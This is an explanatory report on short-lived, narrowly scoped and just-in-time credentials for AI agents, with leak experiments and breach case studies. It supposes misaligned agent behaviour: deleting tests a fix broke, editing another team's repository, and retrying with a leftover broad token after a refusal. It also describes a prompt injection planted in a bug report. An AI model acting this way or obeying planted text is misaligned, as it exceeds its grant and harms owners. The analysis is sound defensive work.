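# Short-lived, narrowly scoped and just-in-time credentials for AI agents

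## What makes a credential short-lived, narrow or just-in-time?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out, for instance by querying a database or pushing code. The systems they access require a credential, which is data, such as a password, key, access token or certificate, that a system accepts as proof that its holder may do something. Many agents use long-lived keys, which work for months or until someone withdraws them, and which often give access to much more than the task requires.

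A short-lived credential expires soon after issue, a narrowly scoped one works for only one resource or task, and a just-in-time one is created only when a task needs it. These properties serve different purposes, and an organisation can adopt any of them without the others, though advice on the subject tends to recommend all three together.

### From the agent to the decision

When an agent saves a change to a file in a code repository, the program that hosts the language model contacts the repository's server, not the model itself. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a structured call that names a tool and its arguments, the host program executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it may influence what comes next. The host program usually also holds the credential and sends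 it to the server with the request.

The server checks that the credential it received is genuine, either by looking it up or by checking its signature. It also checks that the credential has not expired or been revoked, meaning cancelled early. Then it compares the requested action with the credential's scope, the set of actions and resources that the credential allows. If everything matches, the server saves the file. Otherwise it returns an error.

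The server normally doesn't see the user's instruction, so it cannot tell that the developer wanted a small fix to an invoice page and never asked for changes to the login code. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who or what sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether the sender may perform a particular action. They point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. The person who asked, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. This can lead to what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Expiry dates and scopes only roughly approximate the user's intent, but the server can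 check them.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

An API key is the simplest case. The provider of a service generates a fixed string once, and a program sends it with every request to the service's API (application programming interface), which is how programs use the service. These keys often have no expiry date.

Access tokens grew out of an effort to stop people from giving their passwords to outside applications. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The application has to store the password, and it gets overly broad access that the user cannot limit in duration or extent. The user can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

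OAuth lets an application access a user's data without the user's password. The application asks the user for permission and receives a grant, which it presents to an authorization server. That server checks the application and the grant, then issues an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The application presents the token to the server that holds the data. Hardt gives the example of a user who lets a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. An AI agent can take the printing service's place without any change to the procedure.

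Access tokens normally last minutes or hours, and users would not put up with approving the same application every hour. OAuth therefore adds the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application sends only to the authorization server, in exchange for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. This keeps the refresh token away from the servers that handle everyday requests, but it is a more valuable target for theft than an access token. A service that advertises ten-minute access tokens can still depend on a refresh token that lasts for years. An IETF draft notes that OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting", although many authorization servers have since begun to shorten their lifetimes.

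A certificate is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. Its holder proves the right to use it with the matching private key, which is not sent with the request. Most access tokens, however, are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the short-lived certificates that running programs receive under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software by where and how it runs. An issuing service supplies the certificate only after verifying properties of the process that requests it. The certificate proves that the process is trusted but does not guarantee what it will do next, which is a problem when the process is an agent.

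Short-lived credentials are older than the web. Static passwords and keys came first, and in the 1980s engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Kerberos, a login system in which a user types a password once and receives a ticket good for some hours. The user's computer exchanges this ticket for others, each of which works for one service. Cloud providers later offered something similar to programs. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* describes credentials that Amazon's cloud service generates on request and stops recognising after a few minutes to several hours. AWS now advises customers to use them whenever possible and to keep long-term keys out of application code. The code-hosting service GitHub introduced finer-grained tokens later, in October 2022. GitHub (2022) described its older tokens as reaching every repository that the user could reach and "allowed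 to live forever". Agents arrived while this shift away from long-lived, broad credentials was still under way, and a single agent can need many credentials. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, mentions a sales and marketing agent at the software company Postman that uses 16 of them, from 12 providers.

### Three separate properties

A credential's lifetime, the time from issue to expiry, limits when it works, and its scope limits what it can do. Issuing credentials just in time limits how many exist at once.

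A credential can be both narrow and permanent. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains how a developer can create a token that only reads the contents of one private repository and never expires, if the organisation's policy permits it. The default maximum for such fine-grained tokens is 366 days, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*. Someone who finds a non-expiring token in an old backup three years later can still read that repository, but cannot change it or open any other private one.

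The opposite case is a five-minute administrator token, which is short-lived but broad. In five minutes, its holder can delete a great deal or create a permanent key that still works after the token expires. GitHub's installation access token is a milder example. A program requests one when it needs it, and the token expires after one hour. According to GitHub, if the request doesn't list particular repositories and permissions, the token gets all the repositories and permissions that the program's installation has.

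Just-in-time issuance and a short lifetime are separate properties, and a credential can have one without the other. Suppose a company's agents start 240 tasks a day, evenly spread, and each task gets a new token that lasts one hour. The company issues 10 tokens an hour, so on average 10 are valid at any time. If each task instead gets a new key that never expires and that nobody deletes, issuance is still just-in-time, but after thirty days there are 7,200 working keys. The company would have had fewer keys to lose if all the agents had shared one. Conversely, a timer that writes a new one-hour token to a file every hour, whether or not any agent is running, provides short lifetimes but leaves a working token in the file even when no agent needs it.

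### A coding agent and one bug

A developer asks a coding agent to fix one bug in a repository named `billing`. The error reports are in a folder named `crash-logs` in a cloud storage bucket. The agent needs write access to `billing`, read access to `crash-logs`, and nothing else.

In the common arrangement, the developer puts two existing credentials into a settings file on the machine where the agent runs. One is a "classic" GitHub personal access token, the older type, which GitHub warns can access every repository that its owner can. It needs no expiry date, and although GitHub removes tokens that have gone unused for a year, a token that an agent uses every week stays valid indefinitely. The other is a long-term cloud key with all the permissions of its account, which in this example include reading and writing every bucket the company has.

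In the target arrangement, the organisation registers the agent as a GitHub App, an identity separate from any employee's. When the task starts, a credential broker (a service that checks who is asking and issues a temporary credential for another system) obtains two new credentials. The first is an installation access token that covers only `billing` and lets the agent change files and propose the changes for review. The second is a temporary cloud credential that can only read `crash-logs`. Both expire after an hour. The broker still needs a long-lived secret, the app's private key, to sign its requests to GitHub, but the agent cannot read the broker's memory or files, where the key is kept.

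Developers have some reason to keep the common arrangement. It needs no setup, and GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens cannot yet replace the classic ones everywhere. GitHub says that fine-grained tokens cannot, for example, access several organisations at once or be used to contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member.

Surveys suggest that agents still commonly share credentials with other software. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, published in November 2026. Three in ten gave agents the credentials that their other API-calling programs already used, and about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents. Only 9% had a process for retiring an agent, a low share given that some keys stay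 valid until someone revokes them.

Among companies that call themselves API-first, meaning that they design the API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. Pogorelec connects this difference with the larger number of agents that API-first companies run. According to Pogorelec, the researchers caution that the survey shows only correlation and that the API-first group leans towards executives, who may not know what their teams do from day to day. Otsuka and colleagues cite a different survey, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys.

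These figures are about credential sharing, so they are only indirect evidence on lifetime and scope. A company could share a narrow token that expires in an hour. Postman also sells a product for this problem. The surveys do support the claim that many companies could not cut off one misbehaving agent without cutting off other programs too. Hardt made the same complaint about passwords in 2012.

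### Theft, hijacking and the agent's own conduct

A credential can cause harm when someone steals it and uses it elsewhere, when an attacker manipulates the agent that holds it, or when the agent misuses it on its own.

All three properties affect the risk from theft. Lifetime determines how long a stolen copy keeps working, which is at most an hour for the `billing` token and indefinitely for the classic one. How much a short lifetime helps depends on how quickly thieves act. Scope determines what the thief gets, and just-in-time issuance determines how many credentials there are to find. Chehab objects that short-lived tokens only reduce the time available for an attack, and that the real problem is possession, because a key that reaches an engineer's machine spreads. The evidence comes from GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked secrets, which found that a live secret ends up in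 eight places on the same machine on average. Chehab proposes using a Postman product to keep the key away from people and agents altogether. The objection is partly right, since an hour is plenty for a thief who is already waiting. But the eight copies are a better argument for short lifetimes than against them, because they all expire at the same moment without anyone having to find them.

A hijacked agent is one that an attacker steers, usually by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent retrieves and follows. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. The bug report is an obvious place to plant instructions for the coding agent. A stranger could add a paragraph telling the agent to copy the code of another private repository into a public comment. The classic token allows the agent to do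 this, and Kim and colleagues list real attacks that reached private GitHub repositories by prompt injection. With the `billing` token, GitHub refuses the request.

In that case, the token's narrow scope limited what the attacker could do. A one-hour lifetime would have made little difference, because the agent can carry out the planted instruction in seconds, while its credential is still valid. Lifetime matters only if the attacker has the agent send the token itself to an outside address, because the stolen token then works only until it expires. Even with the narrow token, the attacker can use whatever access the task needs, so the agent can still plant a flaw in `billing` or copy the crash logs into it. Keeping the key from the agent does not prevent this either, as long as the agent can still have requests sent in its name.

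The last case has no attacker. A mistaken agent misunderstands the task, and a misaligned agent pursues something its user did not want. The coding agent might delete the tests that its fix has broken, or try to change another team's repository because that is the quickest repair. The narrow token stops the change to the other repository but not the deletion of the tests, because the developer gave the agent permission to write to `billing`. Otsuka and colleagues make the general point that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

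Short lifetimes and just-in-time issuance do help a little with an errant agent, because they leave fewer stray credentials for it to pick up. Chehab says one of Postman's reasons for clearing keys off engineers' laptops is that an AI might find one and do something nobody intended. For the coding agent, the developer therefore has to remove the classic token and the cloud key from the machine when the new arrangement begins. If they stay in the settings file, an agent that is refused with the narrow token can try the broad one.

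## How quickly are leaked credentials found, and how long do they keep working?

A short lifetime's protection against theft depends on how quickly thieves act. Researchers measure this by leaking keys on purpose. They create a key for a cloud account that holds nothing of value, publish it where a careless developer might, and log every attempt to use it. They call such a decoy a honeypot. To learn how long leaked keys keep working, researchers collect keys that others published by accident and test them again months or years later.

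### Keys leaked on purpose

Clutch Security (2024), a company that sells credential security, left AWS keys on code-hosting sites, package registries (public collections of reusable code), snippet sites and developer forums. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used the keys on GitHub and on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software, within a few minutes. They took several hours to use keys on the Python registry PyPI, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Postman's community forum, and one to five days on GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and several other sites. Nobody used the keys on the JavaScript registry npm or in private snippets on GitHub.

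Other experiments contradict many of these results. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that in a similar test by the firm Cybenari, the fastest first use took less than 60 seconds for a key on npm and 6.9 days for a key on Docker Hub. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) describes a key that went unused for a week in a public GitLab repository. The time to first use at a given site probably depends on whether a handful of scanners are monitoring it at the time, so none of these figures is a stable property of the site.

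The results for GitHub are more consistent. Cybenari's key there lasted 127 seconds, and Comparitech reports its result in the title *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*. *CloudKeys in the Air*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, describes an attacker who found and used keys within five minutes in 2023. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports a slower average of 17 minutes across GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and a fastest time of nine minutes. One reason for the speed is that GitHub publishes a feed of public events that anyone can follow (ramimac.me).

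The most informative GitHub experiment is Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), because it varied how long the keys were visible. Codatus put a working AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories, then made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The earliest use came six minutes after a repository became public, and most first uses came at about eight minutes. No outsider used a key from the repositories that were public for 60 seconds, although the experiment's author, who posts as peternovakdev, had expected that to be long enough.

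A delay in GitHub's public event feed probably explains the gap. GitHub's *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018) announced that events would appear in the feed only after five minutes. A scanner that relies on the feed cannot learn of a newly public repository before then, and it still has to download the files and test the key. Some keys leaked on GitHub can be used sooner. The company left its other event feeds running in real time, and both Cybenari and Comparitech recorded faster uses.

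These experiments measure time from when the key becomes public, while CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measures it from when a stranger reads the key. Over five days in May 2026, CyberDesserts ran a server that looked like AI infrastructure, with decoy AWS keys in the kind of settings file where AI applications often keep them. In six cases, the first request to AWS came between about 30 and 105 seconds after the file was read, and in a seventh it came after 37 minutes. In several cases one machine read the key and another used it, too quickly for a person to have passed it between them. Most of Codatus' eight minutes was therefore probably spent discovering the repository, and a thief who scans servers directly doesn't have to wait for GitHub's feed.

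### A first use is often only a test

Outsiders used Codatus' keys 139 times. One operation accounted for 126 of these uses and called only GetCallerIdentity, an AWS request that returns the account a key belongs to and changes nothing. Another eight came from a machine running TruffleHog, an open-source tool that finds leaked secrets, which made the same call. The last five, about 4% of the total, went further than checking that the key worked. They came from a single machine that listed the account's virtual machines and database tables, and they involved two of the 75 repositories.

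Many of those who test leaked keys may not be criminals. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, a guest diary for the security training organisation SANS, Pack (2024) describes keys on GitHub that triggered so many alerts within minutes that Pack turned the alerts off. Almost all of the attempts came from one company, which Pack doesn't name. A key in the source code of a shopping website was tested only once, after three days, by someone using a VPN to hide their location. Pack warns that the sample is small, and concludes that the person who finds a leaked key could be working for a security company, a researcher or an attacker.

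Academics also test keys this way. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed credentials and checked the AWS keys it found with GetCallerIdentity. If one of those keys had been a honeypot, its owner would have logged the check as an intrusion.

The time to first contact shows how soon a thief could act, but it is a poor measure of the time to first harm. Some thieves skip the harmless GetCallerIdentity check. Cabra's team never saw it, and the first requests it logged were for information about the account's spending and the AI models available in it. A thief who has tested a key can also keep it for later. In the Codatus experiment, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again, and the busiest operation kept rechecking its keys for a day. CyberDesserts recorded checks at least 17 hours after it had shut the server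 down, long after a one-hour token would have expired.

### What AWS's quarantine blocks

GitHub scans public repositories for secrets and reports AWS keys to Amazon, which automatically attaches a quarantine policy to the key's user and notifies the account's owner. The March 2026 version of the policy blocks the user from starting virtual machines, creating new users or keys, reading or deleting stored files, and running language models through Amazon's Bedrock service, among many other actions. The key otherwise keeps working. AWS says that disabling it entirely could disrupt the customer's production systems.

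A quarantined key can still be used for anything that is not on Amazon's list, provided the key already had permission for it. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises cloud economist Corey Quinn's analysis of what a thief could do with such a key. The thief can switch to other roles in the account, each with its own permissions, and run commands on machines that are already running. The thief can also stop the audit log and delete it, or fill a storage bucket with files and lock them so that nobody can remove them without deleting the whole account. The Next Web notes that this is one practitioner's reading of the policy and not a demonstrated attack. However, the reading is easy to check against Amazon's list, which includes none of these actions.

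The quarantine's effect therefore depends on the key's scope. A long-term key that could only read the coding agent's `crash-logs` folder would lose its only permission, while an administrator's key would keep many.

The quarantine's speed also varies. In Unit 42's experiment, AWS applied it within two minutes of the leak, before the attacker arrived. Unit 42 found that it would have prevented the attack, which aimed to mine cryptocurrency on rented machines, so the researchers had to remove it to see what the attacker would do. On GitLab, the ramimac.me post reports a quarantine 22 seconds after publication, but only after a secret-scanning feature that is off by default was switched on. The first GitLab key, published without that feature, was still not quarantined after a week. Codatus' keys were quarantined after 4.5 to 9 hours, although outsiders had started using some of them six minutes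 after the leak. The difference between the Unit 42 and Codatus results may arise because Unit 42 added new files to a public repository, while Codatus made existing private repositories public, but neither experiment tested this.

Clutch has published a free tool that disables a key as soon as AWS flags it. Anyone who installs it accepts that disabling a leaked key may stop their own software.

### Leaked keys that work for years

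Most owners are slow to revoke leaked keys. The best evidence comes from Demir and colleagues, who have no product to sell. They analysed web pages as a browser would load them, including scripts built only when a site goes live, which a search of source code would miss. They found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI. This is a minimum, because they tested credentials for only those 14 services but saw signs of 557 types.

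Demir and colleagues checked older copies of the same pages and found that the credentials had been public for 12 months on average. Some had been public for five years, the furthest back they looked. Many also gave broad access. The 119 GitHub tokens allowed changes to the code in 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and one token covered 3,496 repositories.

Demir and colleagues then wrote to the owners they could reach and checked the credentials every day for two weeks. The number still visible on the websites fell by about half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the credential from the page without cancelling it, which doesn't help if someone has already copied it or an archive has kept the old page. After 172 days, 660 of the 1,175 still worked. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought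 deletion was enough, while others no longer used the credential or used it in so many places that replacing it would take a lot of work.

Two companies that sell tools for finding leaked secrets report even longer survival. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) followed secrets it had found in public repositories and confirmed as valid. In January 2026, 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 77% of those from 2025. A year earlier, nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets had still worked, so fewer than one in ten of those stopped working over the following year. Owners seem to revoke a leaked secret early or, in most cases, not at all. GitGuardian says that teams leave secrets in place because replacing them could cause an outage.

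Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports on 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked since August 2022, all of which worked when the company first found them. 88% still worked in August 2026. Among the working keys whose creation date Truffle Security could read, the median age was five years. AWS had quarantined 929 of the users behind these keys, and 112 of those users had a version of the quarantine policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left a flagged key active for about three years or more.

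Both companies profit from alarm about leaks. The 88% also needs context, because the median account behind a working key spent only three cents in July 2026. The typical key therefore belongs to an abandoned experiment, and its owner has little reason to revoke it. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account. Demir and colleagues also found that more than half of the credentials in their study still worked almost six months after a warning, which suggests that the companies' figures are not far off.

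### Secrets in agents' settings files

Agents' configuration files are a new place for such keys to leak. Many agents connect to databases, search engines and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside software. The user lists the tools in a configuration file, and each tool usually needs a credential. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. Popular MCP set-up guides contribute to these leaks because they often tell users to paste the API key straight into the file.

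The 8.8% and 64% figures measure different things. The 64% covers only secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid, while the 8.8% is a share of everything in the files that looked like a secret. GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of secret, such as private keys and custom tokens, so the true number of working ones may be higher. Of those it confirmed, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which normally contain the database's address and password.

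Keys for AI services also leak through Docker Hub. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 working credentials in software packages there, 81 of them for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. Coding agents may also contribute to leaks by writing code that contains credentials. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub. It adds that a developer still decides what to publish, so the difference may partly reflect who uses such tools and how quickly they work.

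### How much a shorter lifetime helps

A simple model puts the speed of thieves and the lifetime of credentials together. Suppose a credential has lifetime *L* and leaks at a random moment during its life, and the thief needs time *D* to find it and start using it. The time left at the moment of the leak is then equally likely to be anything between zero and *L*. The credential still works for the thief if more than *D* is left, which has probability

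max(0, 1 − *D*/*L*).

When it does work, the thief has somewhere between zero and *L* − *D* to use it, or (*L* − *D*)/2 on average. Multiplying this by the probability gives the expected usable time for *L* greater than *D*:

(*L* − *D*)² / (2*L*).

The table uses two values of *D*. Eight minutes is the typical time to first contact in the Codatus experiment, and 90 seconds is close to what CyberDesserts measured for thieves who read keys directly from a server.

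| Lifetime *L* | Still works, *D* = 8 min | Expected usable time | Still works, *D* = 90 s | Expected usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | none | 70% | 1.2 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 47% | 1.6 minutes | 90% | 6.1 minutes |
| 1 hour | 87% | 22.5 minutes | 97.5% | 28.5 minutes |
| 90 days | 99.99% | 45 days | 99.999% | 45 days |

With *D* at eight minutes, shortening a credential's lifetime from 90 days to one hour hardly changes the chance that the thief gets a working credential, but it cuts the expected usable time by a factor of about 2,900, to 22 minutes. An attacker can still do harm in that time. The one that Unit 42 watched made more than 400 requests in seven minutes. The thief is likely to get nothing only if the lifetime is close to *D*, which can be very short.

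The model also helps explain a result that Clutch Security uses to argue against rotation, the practice of replacing credentials on a schedule. Clutch replaced keys every hour, leaked each new one, and found that attackers compromised them at the same rate as before. This is to be expected, because a key that leaks right after it is issued has its full hour left, and attackers on the busiest sites need only minutes. The experiment shows that hourly rotation doesn't stop attackers from finding a fresh key. In its announcement, Clutch doesn't report how long attackers could use each key, which is what a short lifetime reduces.

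Real leaks don't happen at random moments in a credential's life. If a developer pastes a new token into a public file, a thief can use it for almost its whole lifetime, so the table is too optimistic. Perhaps more often, a credential sits in a repository's history or an old software package for months before anyone outside sees it. A one-hour token would have expired long before then, so the table is too pessimistic. The 90-day row also assumes that the key stops working after 90 days. Surveys of leaked keys suggest that keys with no expiry date often stay usable for years.

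The model fails when the thief is already inside the machine where the agent runs, for instance through a malicious software package. *D* is then close to zero. A single stolen token would still work for half its lifetime on average, but the agent's software keeps fetching new tokens, and the thief can copy each one. Access therefore lasts as long as the thief stays on the machine, whether each token lasts five minutes or a day. Token lifetime matters again only once someone has removed the thief, because the last stolen token then stops working within *L*.

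## What have breaches through long-lived credentials shown?

Reports on real breaches can show what a thief does with a key to something valuable, if victims or investigators publish enough detail. Honeypot keys can't show this because they lead to empty accounts. The reports also help readers judge whether the thief would have failed if the credential had lasted only an hour, allowed less, or been sender-constrained, meaning that it works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. These are judgments about events that didn't happen, but the published timelines often narrow the possible answers considerably.

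### Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials

On 18 October 2023, an intruder in the systems of Okta, which handles logins for other businesses, obtained credentials belonging to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that the company missed four out of thousands because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

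One of the four credentials was an access token that allowed remote access to Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The other three were service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. One had administrator rights over the bug tracker, one gave access to the source code system, and one gave access to an AWS environment with no customer data in it. Prince and colleagues don't give the credentials' ages.

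The thief first used the stolen credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the theft. By the time Cloudflare noticed, on 23 November, the thief had read 202 wiki pages and 36 bug tickets, including some about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, and had made archives of 76 code repositories, which Cloudflare treats as stolen. To clean up, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. This work was the company's top priority for over a month.

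A credential lifetime of either one hour or three weeks would have stopped this thief. Expiry would also have dealt with the cause of the mistake, because a credential with an end date stops working even if its owner has forgotten it or misjudged whether anyone uses it.

Scope also mattered. The AWS account gave the thief no useful access, but the administrator account let them create a user who looked like an ordinary employee and later install remote-control software on the server. Cloudflare disabled the stolen account 35 minutes after the first alert, but the thief's last recorded activity came 18 hours later. A short lifetime would therefore have helped less if the thief had acted at once.

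### Salesloft Drift's store of customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which makes Drift, connected it to customers' other software, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections. Anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud account could therefore reach its customers' Salesforce data, although most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app.

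CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that, according to Salesloft, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took tokens. Salesloft did not give the date of the theft or the age of the tokens, so outsiders cannot tell how long the intruder held them before using them.

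*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, and that the thief had used a Python program to automate the theft from each one.

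Cloudflare was a victim again and published a timeline (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and came back on 13, 14 and 16 August to study the data and count the records. On 17 August, the thief logged in from a new address and copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the theft six days later.

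The support cases were valuable because customers paste credentials into them. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues think credentials were the main target throughout, and they saw the thief search the stolen data for AWS keys and passwords.

One-hour access tokens would have done little to prevent this theft. The mass revocation suggests that Drift also held refresh tokens, which the thief could have used to replace each access token as it expired. Even without a refresh token, the thief could have completed the three-minute export within an hour by skipping the four days of preparation. A narrower scope would have helped more. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, which should not require permission to export every support case in bulk.

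Evidence from Okta, which was also a Drift customer, suggests that tying a token to its sender can stop a thief from using it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. An address is a weaker check than a private key, but it was enough in this case. Neither check stops a thief who sends requests from inside Drift's own systems, and a private key stored next to the tokens would probably have been stolen with them.

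Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how attackers, from late October 2025, took working Salesforce tokens from another connected application in much the same way as in the Drift breach.

### Trivy's incomplete rotation

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, scans software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically each time they build their code, so whoever controls Trivy can run code inside thousands of other organisations' build systems.

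In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a personal access token for `aqua-bot`, Aqua's automation account. Snyk reports that the token covered the whole organisation and that at least 33 workflows used it. Robert's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* gives a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer compiled from GitHub's logs. The first unauthorised use of the token came about 12 hours after the pull request (a proposed code change) that triggered the workflow.

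The attacker deleted years of Trivy releases and published a malicious extension for a popular code editor, which tried to misuse the AI coding agents on developers' machines. Aqua Security disclosed the attack and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but the attacker returned eighteen days later. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes the return to a credential rotation that was "not fully comprehensive" and left the attacker with working credentials.

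Mondoo's *CVE 2026 33634* adds that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The rotation took a few days, and such a delay can defeat a rotation even if the owner eventually replaces everything. This can happen, for example, when a project has a repository token that can start builds and keeps a publishing password in a store that builds can read.

1. An intruder steals the repository token.
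2. The owners notice. They create a new publishing password, put it in the store and cancel the old one, but have not yet reached the repository token.
3. The intruder uses the old repository token to start a build that reads the store, and copies the new password.
4. The owners replace the repository token. Every old credential is now dead, and the rotation looks complete.
5. The intruder still has the new publishing password, which the owners have no reason to suspect.

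The remedy is to cancel every old credential before storing any new one. Builds and releases stop in the meantime, which makes it tempting to replace credentials one by one instead. It is uncertain whether the attacker read Aqua's new credentials. Mondoo describes it as possible, and the maintainers, whom Snyk quotes, say only that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens". A credential that Aqua overlooked would have had the same result.

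On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system to point to malicious code. Projects that referred to the component by one of those labels ran that code without changing anything. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and tokens from the build machine, sent them to the attacker and then ran the normal scan, so the output looked as expected. Aqua contained the attack in about three hours, but on 22 March the attacker regained access, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

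If the malicious component could not reach the attacker's server, it would create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. Aqua Security points out that this fallback needed a user's personal access token and would have failed with the default job token, the temporary credential that GitHub gives to each build. A narrower credential would thus have blocked the fallback, but not the direct upload to the attacker's server, which needed no GitHub credential.

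A one-hour token lifetime might have prevented the first attack on Aqua, if the attacker took the token when the pull request triggered the workflow and then waited half a day to use it. It would have helped even more with the recovery. When credentials last an hour, the owners can fix the vulnerability, stop issuing new credentials and wait an hour for everything the intruder copied to expire, without needing a complete list of stolen credentials. A token limited to one workflow would also have given the attacker far less access than one shared by 33 workflows. Sender-constraining the token would have helped only if the workflow couldn't access the private key, since the attacker was running code inside the workflow.

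Short credential lifetimes would have done less to protect the projects that ran the malicious scanner, because the code sent their credentials out immediately and the attacker could have used them within minutes.

### Vercel and an AI tool's Google access

The attack on Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began at Context.ai, a much smaller company. Context.ai offered an "AI Office Suite" in which AI agents wrote documents and presentations and could act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings permitted.

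In about February 2026, malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole the employee's credentials, according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026). In March, the attacker used them to enter Context.ai's AWS environment, where the company kept its users' OAuth tokens. The attacker then used a Vercel employee's token to get into that employee's Google account the same month. Context.ai's product had launched in June 2025, so the permission behind the token was at most about nine months old.

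From the Google account, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. Vercel (2026) says the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a hosted program reads when it starts, often including API keys and database passwords. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive to prevent anyone from reading it back, but this was off by default. The attacker read only variables without that mark, from what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. According to a single customer's report, OpenAI warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach, and the key had never existed anywhere but Vercel.

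Context.ai noticed the intruder in March and shut the product down, but learned only in April, from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen tokens. Changing the employee's password might not have helped, because an OAuth permission survives a password change, according to Trend Micro.

A one-hour access token would probably have changed nothing, because Google's access tokens normally last about an hour already. A service whose agents act while the user is away needs a refresh token, and a thief who steals it gets the same lasting access. Narrower scope would more likely have helped. If the employee had let the tool read and write only its own documents, the thief could not have read email and probably could not have taken over the account. The last point is uncertain because Vercel has not disclosed exactly how the attacker got from the Google account into its systems.

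Sender-constrained tokens would have helped if Context.ai had kept the private key somewhere the thief couldn't copy it, such as dedicated hardware. The thief could then have used the tokens only from inside Context.ai's systems, and only until the company shut those systems down.

Shorter lifetimes would have made more difference for the customers' own keys, at the end of the chain. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or their whole account was not enough, because the keys in it might still give access to other systems. This warning would have been unnecessary if the keys had expired within an hour.

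### CISA's keys on GitHub

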